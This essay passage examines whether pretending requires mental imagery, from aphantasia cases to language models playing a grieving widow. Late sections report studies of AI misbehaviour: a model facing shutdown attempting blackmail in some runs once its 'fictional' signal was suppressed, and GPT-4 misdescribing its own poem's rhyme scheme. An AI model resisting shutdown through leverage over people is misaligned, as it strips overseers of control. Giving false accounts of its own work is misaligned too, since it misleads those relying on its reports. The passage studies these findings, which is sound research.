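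Arcangeli's explanation depends on her distinction between imagery, which is a kind of content, and sensory imagination, which is an attitude. In principle someone could lack the imagery, the attitude or both. She thinks most people with aphantasia lack only the attitude. On her view, they have images that help them rotate shapes but can't use those images to recreate the experience of seeing. This might explain why their pupils don't shrink, if pupils respond only when a person recreates that experience.

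Arcangeli suggests that people with aphantasia either consider a mental image in some way other than sensory imagination or have mental processes that use the image without their involvement. Phillips fairly objects that she doesn't explain how the first option differs from sensory imagination, and that the second is very close to unconscious imagery. But Arcangeli's point that people who can't imagine in a sensory way may still imagine in other ways doesn't depend on her explanation.

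Spared spatial imagery best explains most of the results, and verbal strategies and general knowledge account for much of the rest. Some people with aphantasia may also have unconscious visual imagery, especially when they aren't trying to visualise, but there is no good evidence that it explains their success at these tasks. Blomkvist's theory is compatible with all of this because it is about why imagery is missing, not what people do without it.

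### The father takes the call

Suppose the girl with the banana hands it to her father, who has never had a visual image. He listens, says Grandma wants to know what's for lunch, and hands it back. He is plainly pretending. Whether he is a counterexample to the claim that pretending requires imagery depends on what explains his aphantasia and on which of the four senses of "requires" we mean.

He can't refute the weakest claim, that imagery enriches pretending, because that claim is compatible with people pretending without imagery. To test it, researchers would have to compare how much people with and without imagery get out of pretending. The table shows whether he would refute each of the three stronger claims if "imagery" includes all the senses, spatial imagery and unconscious imagery.

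| If the father has... | Imagery is part of pretending | Imagery causes pretending | Children need imagery to learn to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious imagery | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Spatial imagery but no imagery of how things look | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| No imagery, only words and knowledge | Refuted | Refuted as a claim about everyone | Refuted, if he never had imagery |
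| A fault in episodic memory | Refuted only if the fault leaves him with no imagery | The same, as a claim about everyone | Refuted only if he never had any imagery |
| Imagery, but no attitude of sensory imagination | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| No imagery, with or without the attitude | Refuted | Refuted as a claim about everyone | Refuted, if he never had imagery |

Even if he has imagery, that would not show that he needs it to pretend. If he has spatial imagery, for instance, he may use it to find the bathroom at night but not to pretend that a banana is a phone. His case neither refutes nor supports the claims, so they are listed in the table as "not refuted".

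The answers also change if the claims are about a narrower kind of imagery. The father would refute the claim that pretending requires *conscious* images of how things look, on every explanation considered here. If he is right that he has never had a visual image, he would also refute the claim that children have to picture a telephone to learn the game. People who say that pretending requires imagery often seem to mean visual images, and aphantasia is already strong evidence against that claim. To save it, they have to extend it to imagery that the father can't see, or can't notice at all.

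The claim about causes is harder to refute by pointing to a single person. Van Leeuwen, who thinks that images guide people's movements when they pretend, could accept that the father uses words and still say that images guide his daughter. His claim would be in doubt only if the father could do everything she can when pretending, including stroking a cat that isn't there. Even then, images might guide her movements but not his.

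### Is he only supposing?

Kind might say that the father is supposing that Grandma is on the phone but not imagining it. This would protect premise B, that imagining requires imagery, but not the argument's conclusion, that pretending requires imagery. If the father is pretending and has no imagery, that conclusion is false, whatever we call his state of mind. Kind would have to either give up premise A, that pretending requires imagining, or deny that the father is pretending. That denial seems hard to justify, since he knows it's a banana, treats it as a phone and makes up what Grandma says.

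The reply still matters for premise B, and Kind's own tests could help decide whether it is true. She thinks imagining is a skill and supposing isn't. If the father took an improvisation class and his calls from Grandma got funnier and more convincing, he would seem to be getting better at something that isn't supposing. A critic might say he was only getting better at inventing dialogue, so her test of resistance would also be useful. Researchers could ask people with global aphantasia first to suppose and then to imagine that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. If they felt resistance only when they tried to imagine it, they would be distinguishing imagining from supposing without using images.

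If they noticed no difference, that would support Kind's view, but not conclusively. They might have learned to treat "imagine" as a figure of speech, as many people with aphantasia do with "picture", and so take both instructions to mean the same thing.

### Finding someone with no imagery at all

The best test would be whether someone with global aphantasia, and no measurable spatial or unconscious imagery, can pretend. Such people must be rare. Phillips cites a survey of 434 people in which 3.1 per cent reported no visual-object imagery, 3.5 per cent reported no spatial imagery and only one person reported lacking both. But researchers could begin with the volunteers surveyed by Digard and colleagues, well over a thousand of whom scored 16 on the VVIQ and said that all their other senses were affected.

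Researchers would first have to exclude people who have some imagery. About 30 per cent of people who score 16 say they get brief flashes of it, and many dream in images. The remaining volunteers could do the grid task while talking and while tapping, as MX did, and rotate shapes while the researchers looked for the electrical signal that accompanies rotation. The ideal volunteer would do badly on some of these tasks. People suspect hidden imagery in aphantasia because those who have it do so well, so there would be less reason to suspect it in someone who couldn't rotate a shape or remember a grid without words.

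To look for unconscious imagery, the researchers would need to test people both when they are trying to visualise and when they aren't. They could repeat the rivalry experiment, once asking people to imagine a red apple and once asking them not to. They could also scan people while they listen to a dog barking, and check whether the activity in their visual cortex resembles the activity when they see a dog. Ideally, they would also scan people while they pretend. For example, someone could lie still in the scanner and play a shopkeeper over the intercom, selling imaginary melons to a customer in the next room, while the researchers look for signs of unconscious images of melons.

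Those who passed all these tests could then act out scenes for judges, as in the restaurant study. The scenes should include surprises, because people can play a familiar part from habit. If the customer said that the melons had started to sing, a good pretender might take that into account by offering him a discount on the quieter ones. The judges could rate how well the actors kept track of the scene.

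If someone with no measurable imagery did this well, she would be a strong counterexample to the claim that imagery is part of what pretending is. If her aphantasia was lifelong, she would also be a strong counterexample to the claim that people need imagery to learn to pretend. A defender could still say that she had imagery too faint for any instrument to detect. Nobody could disprove this, but such imagery would not explain anything about how she pretends. If she did badly, her memory might be the reason, so the researchers would also need a comparison group with poor episodic memory but normal imagery, to see whether that group did any better at the same task.

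## Is a language model without imagery thereby unable to pretend?

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, might seem to be the performer without imagery that could test the two-premise argument. Suppose a director is rehearsing a play and her leading actress is ill. She tells a model that it is a ferryman's widow, that the funeral was on Tuesday and that a neighbour has called with soup. She reads the neighbour's lines herself. When she offers the soup, the model replies, "Put it by the stove. He never could stand leeks," although nobody had mentioned leeks.

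If pretending requires imagery and the model has none, it isn't pretending to be a widow, however good its line is. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan sets out the central step of this argument, which is that if Kind is right that imagining requires imagery, and AI systems have no imagery, then they don't imagine. He thinks both premises are open to doubt.

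### Which models might have imagery?

Nanay defines mental imagery as a kind of perceptual representation. Language models that learn only from text have no perceptual system, so they lack imagery in this sense. Even if taking in text counted as perception, any imagery they had would be of text, not of a kitchen with a pot on the stove.

Models that also learn from pictures are harder to classify. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) explains that engineers often train a separate network, an image encoder, to turn pictures into the kind of internal code that the language model uses for words. When the director types her lines, no picture goes through the encoder. The encoder is the nearest thing a model has to the brain's early sensory areas, so on Nanay's definition the model probably has no imagery of the kitchen while the encoder is idle. McCarty and Morales also cite evidence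 that pictorial information turns into something more like words very early in the language network, which counts against the objection that training on pictures has made that network itself partly perceptual.

Langland-Hassan thinks that Nanay's definition might also cover systems that generate pictures, because they respond to prompts, rather than sights, by reusing connections they first formed when learning to recognise things. But his main example doesn't fit this description well. It is a pair of networks, one that makes fake pictures of goats and one that is trained to detect the fakes. Only the second learns to recognise goats, so the first isn't reusing anything it learned by recognising them.

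Suppose the director's system draws the widow's kitchen before each line and then takes in the drawing through its encoder. Because the drawing is now an input like any other, the system is perceiving a picture by Nanay's definition, as a novelist does when she sketches a floor plan and looks at it, and only the processing before the drawing existed could be imagery.

### An umbrella made of letters

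McCarty and Morales gave several models a task, devised by Finke, Pinker and Farah in 1989, that many psychologists thought people could do only with mental images. In one example, the instructions are to imagine a capital D, turn it ninety degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the middle of the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, whose answers the models could not have come across in training. A hundred people each listened to 15 of the 60 sets of instructions and had to answer without drawing. Other people then rated how well each answer fitted the finished figure, from 1 to 5, and the two researchers' own ratings counted for half of the score.

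People averaged 2.85, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 3.65, and OpenAI's GPT-5 3.35. McCarty and Morales say that OpenAI's o3 also beat people, with 3.13, but this difference does not meet the stricter threshold they had set for making so many comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as people, and most older or cheaper models did much worse.

McCarty and Morales consider three ways the models might have succeeded: by reasoning in something like sentences, by reasoning that way with the help of facts about appearance learned from pictures, or by manipulating pictures internally. They doubt the third explanation, and two of their results support that doubt. When they made o3 generate a picture at each step, its average fell to 2.77. GPT-5 also did far better when it could reason at length in words, averaging 3.35 at its highest reasoning setting and 2.04 at its lowest.

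This reasoning also gave the models a written record, which the people lacked. A model that writes down where each stroke of the D ends up can consult what it wrote, as a person can with pencil and paper. That looks more like a substitute for imagery than a form of it.

McCarty and Morales go further and suggest that language alone may be enough for the task. Their results don't support this very well. No model with publicly available weights reached the human average, and the text-only Qwen 3 scored 1.58. A version also trained on pictures scored 1.99, which was not significantly better. The models that beat people came from companies that don't disclose how they build them, and those models may have learned a good deal about shapes from pictures.

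The researchers also mention that the models may represent layout without appearance, as Phillips thinks people with aphantasia typically do. That would be spatial imagery if the representation resembles perception, but not if it is more like a list of positions, and we can't determine which from the scores. We also can't learn much about the widow from them, because she can refuse soup without mentally rotating anything.

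### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity as it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A pattern of internal activity associated with the word appeared as they wrote. The pattern was weaker but still above baseline when the instruction was *not* to think about the word.

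*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which finds the internal pattern that tends to make the model produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Partway through "crookedly", the strongest word at several stages of processing was "orange", and the strongest words at other stages included "imagine", "thinking" and "imagery". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, they found "nine" and then "seven".

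The experiment doesn't show whether the model had an image of an orange. The lens identifies patterns by the words they lead to, so it shows only that the concept of imagery was active, and a person with aphantasia can think about imagery too. The lens could also have missed an image, because it picks up only what corresponds to a single word, and the patterns it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

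The director might use this ability by telling the model to keep the ferry in mind while the widow talks about soup, as she might tell an actress to play the scene with the accident at the back of her mind. These experiments suggest that a model can do something like that. However, merely mentioning a word in the experiments could activate the concept almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it, so the ferry might be active only because the director mentioned it. Imagining that one's husband died on a ferry also involves more than having the concept of a ferry active.

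### Does the missing imagery matter?

If the director's model has no imagery, Kind's 2001 thesis is true, and pretending requires imagining in the same sense, then the model is at most supposing that it is a widow. This conclusion is only as strong as the thesis, and it would apply equally to any person without imagery. If pretending involves a different activity from visualising, as Kind's later work allows, the model's lack of imagery does not show whether it can pretend.

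Nichols and Stich would ask how the model handles the premise that its husband is dead. The leeks seem to be the sort of detail that their Script Elaborator supplies, and the model can supply it without a mental image. But to pretend, on their account, the model also needs beliefs that it keeps separate from the premise, and a desire to behave roughly as a widow would.

Van Leeuwen thinks images guide pretenders' movements, but the model only has to produce words, not move. The transcript of the scene so far can help it do that, as a real pad helps someone who is playing a waiter. His claim is about human beings, so a model that produced the widow's lines without images wouldn't refute it. A robot playing the widow would be a better test. If it had to lay its hand on a coffin that wasn't there, it would need to represent the coffin's location, but not its colour.

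Langland-Hassan's recipe for pretending doesn't mention images either, and in his chapter on AI he adds that if people can imagine without images, AI systems may be able to as well. The recipe does require a desire to seem like a widow, but it is less clear that the model has one. He considers the possibility that such systems have a minimal aim of doing what their prompters want, and compares them to artists who follow a patron's instructions. If they do have that aim, it might be enough for pretending, as Ana's desire for her team to guess the word was at charades.

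So on three of these four accounts, a language model's lack of imagery doesn't rule out pretending. Whether the model is pretending depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, and whether it distinguishes pretense from reality.

Langland-Hassan is inclined to think that all genuinely creative works result from imagining. If he is right and the line about leeks is creative, then the model has imagined something. But this wouldn't show that it was pretending, since a playwright who writes the same line at her desk imagines a widow without pretending to be one.

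### Is anyone playing the widow?

People now commonly describe what language models do as role-play, largely because of *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds 2023). Shanahan and colleagues wanted a way to talk about chatbots in everyday terms without attributing human minds to them. A chatbot's makers typically give the model a hidden text that describes a character, perhaps with some sample dialogue, and the model continues as that character plausibly would. The director's instructions work in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one definite character in advance. They also deny that there is a real character behind the roles. In their view, the helpful assistant is another role, and "it is role-play all the way down". They think it makes little sense to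 say that the model literally has beliefs or intentions.

This is closer to evidence against the idea that models pretend than to support for it. If the model has no beliefs, it doesn't believe that it is a widow, but the same is true of a stone. An actress playing a widow lacks that belief because she knows that she is someone else. Shanahan and colleagues can accept this because they offer role-play as a metaphor.

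*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes people playing the same kind of game. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, and each of them keeps track of both characters. If Cadenza began to talk about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, Roberta might drop out of character to discuss what the game allows. She wants to keep the game going and has her own beliefs about what the Queen would do. In the widow's case, Shanahan and colleagues hold that there are only the beliefs the widow appears to have.

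*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses a similar idea to criticise researchers who say that AI models scheme against their users. It points out that attributing intentions to models is controversial because they have no single identity and can take on many roles. On its own, this is a weak reason to doubt that models have intentions, since a repertory actor plays dozens of parts and still has intentions of his own. It matters more whether the model has anything that corresponds to the actor when he is off stage.

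Some models may have something of the kind. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies usually train these further to behave as a helpful assistant, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after this training. In one experiment, users asked for practical advice and mentioned a recent death in passing. Both versions wrote sympathetic replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" were more active in the further-trained version while it was still processing the user's message. The researchers conclude that the training gives the assistant's point of view a special place in the model. If they are right, the assistant may be more than a role the model happened to play before it played the widow. It still wouldn't follow that the assistant has beliefs in the sense that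 Roberta does.

### What was the husband's name?

Halfway through the scene, the director asks the model, which is playing the widow, what her husband was called, and it answers "Anselm". When the director regenerates the reply, the name changes to Piet. Shanahan and colleagues describe the same thing in twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, gives up guessing, and asks what it was. When she regenerates the answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

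*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the argument more precise. An experimenter asks a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and write "DONE" when it has. The model writes "DONE", but it may not have chosen one. The experimenter repeats the conversation with no randomness until the last question, so the model is in the same state each time and only the final answer varies by chance. If the answers differ, they can't all be numbers the model had chosen earlier.

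Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a different method to test 17 models. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number, repeating this 200 times for each of the ten. If a model had settled on a number, the proportions of "yes" answers across the ten numbers should add up to one. For 11 of the models they added up to less than 0.05, because those models almost always said "no".

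In another of their experiments, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer questions about its size, weight and so on. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues think this is mainly because it had no fixed object in mind. But when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 games, so the missing object can't be the whole explanation.

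None of this is strong evidence that the model isn't pretending to be a widow. An improvising actress might not choose a name for her character's husband until someone asked either. Once "Anselm" is in the transcript, the model can stay consistent with it. The model could also write down a name in advance in notes that the director doesn't see, a remedy that Shanahan and colleagues mention for twenty questions.

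These experiments cast more doubt on a model's reports about its own past states. If the director asks after the scene whether the model knew all along that it was only playing, its "yes" is new text and isn't by itself evidence of what was going on earlier. Kind has suggested that we may not be able to judge whether machines are creative until they can explain how they arrived at their work. Langland-Hassan replies that artists often can't explain this themselves. He also asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, and it gave a detailed account of its choices, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, although the poem rhymed AABB.

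Such reports sometimes have some basis. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also planted the internal pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. Lindsey stresses that this ability is highly unreliable. In a related test, the best models noticed a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

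### Does the model treat the play as a play?

If a model's own account is unreliable, we need other evidence that it distinguishes being a widow from playing one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human character at once but seemed aware that it was role-playing when asked directly. It once answered that it was a large language model but also an engineer. When the researchers altered its internal activity to move it away from the usual assistant, it denied being a language model at all. An actress who stayed in character would also deny being an actress, so the denial doesn't show whether the altered model had lost track of the pretence or was just playing its part more thoroughly.

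A model's internal activity may be more informative. Researchers using the Jacobian lens had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon, a parent and a poet. They report that when it played characters other than Claude, its usual self, the lens picked up the word "fictional", which the model had not written. The signal was much weaker or absent in the base model.

Another of their experiments suggests that such a signal can affect what a model does. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a made-up situation in which it was an office assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" became active as it read, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so the signal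 was only one of several influences. Nobody had asked the model to pretend, so the experiment shows at most that it responded differently to a situation it represented as fictional.

The director could try a similar test. Suppose the widow has to write to the harbour office to cancel her husband's licence, and the model has access to a real email account. If the model is pretending, it should write the letter as part of the scene without sending it, much as the student with the pretend burglar took care not to reach the police. If it did this reliably, but began to send real emails when researchers suppressed "fictional", that would be fairly good evidence that it keeps the play separate from the world, whether or not it can picture the harbour. Nichols and Stich's theory requires this kind of separation, and Langland-Hassan's does too, in a different way.

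### How far does the comparison with aphantasia go?

McCarty and Morales compare their models with people who have aphantasia. Only one of their hundred participants had the lowest possible score on the VVIQ, and that person came fifth on the letter puzzles. Across the group, people with more vivid imagery did no better than the rest. So the models and at least one person may have solved the puzzles without visual images, though not necessarily in the same way. The person had nowhere to write down the steps, and may have relied on spatial imagery.

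The comparison removes an objection for the widow, because if a father who has never had a visual image can pretend that Grandma is on the other end of a banana, then lacking visual images doesn't by itself prevent anyone, or anything, from pretending. But this is no reason to think the model *is* pretending. The father can see the banana and pick it up. He wants to make his daughter laugh, and nobody doubts that he believes it is a banana. He may also have spatial imagery, or be able to imagine the sound of his mother's voice. The model reads and writes text but has no hands or eyes, and people dispute whether it believes or wants anything. Someone who argues from his case to the model's has to establish all of that separately.

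Langland-Hassan argues in a similar way that creativity doesn't require consciousness, and his argument has a similar limitation. He quotes songwriters such as Paul Simon, who tries not to think consciously about what a song should say. But Simon has a lifetime of conscious experience to draw on. His example shows that part of the creative process can be unconscious, but not that a system with no consciousness at all could create or pretend.

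The father and the model also learned differently. He learned to pretend by playing with other people, and if he has no imagery in any sense, he did so without imagery of his own. The model learned from plays, novels and letters, most of whose authors presumably had mental images. The line about the leeks may come partly from a writer who once pictured a man pushing away his bowl. So even if the model pretends without imagery, that wouldn't show that pretending would have developed among people who had never had any.
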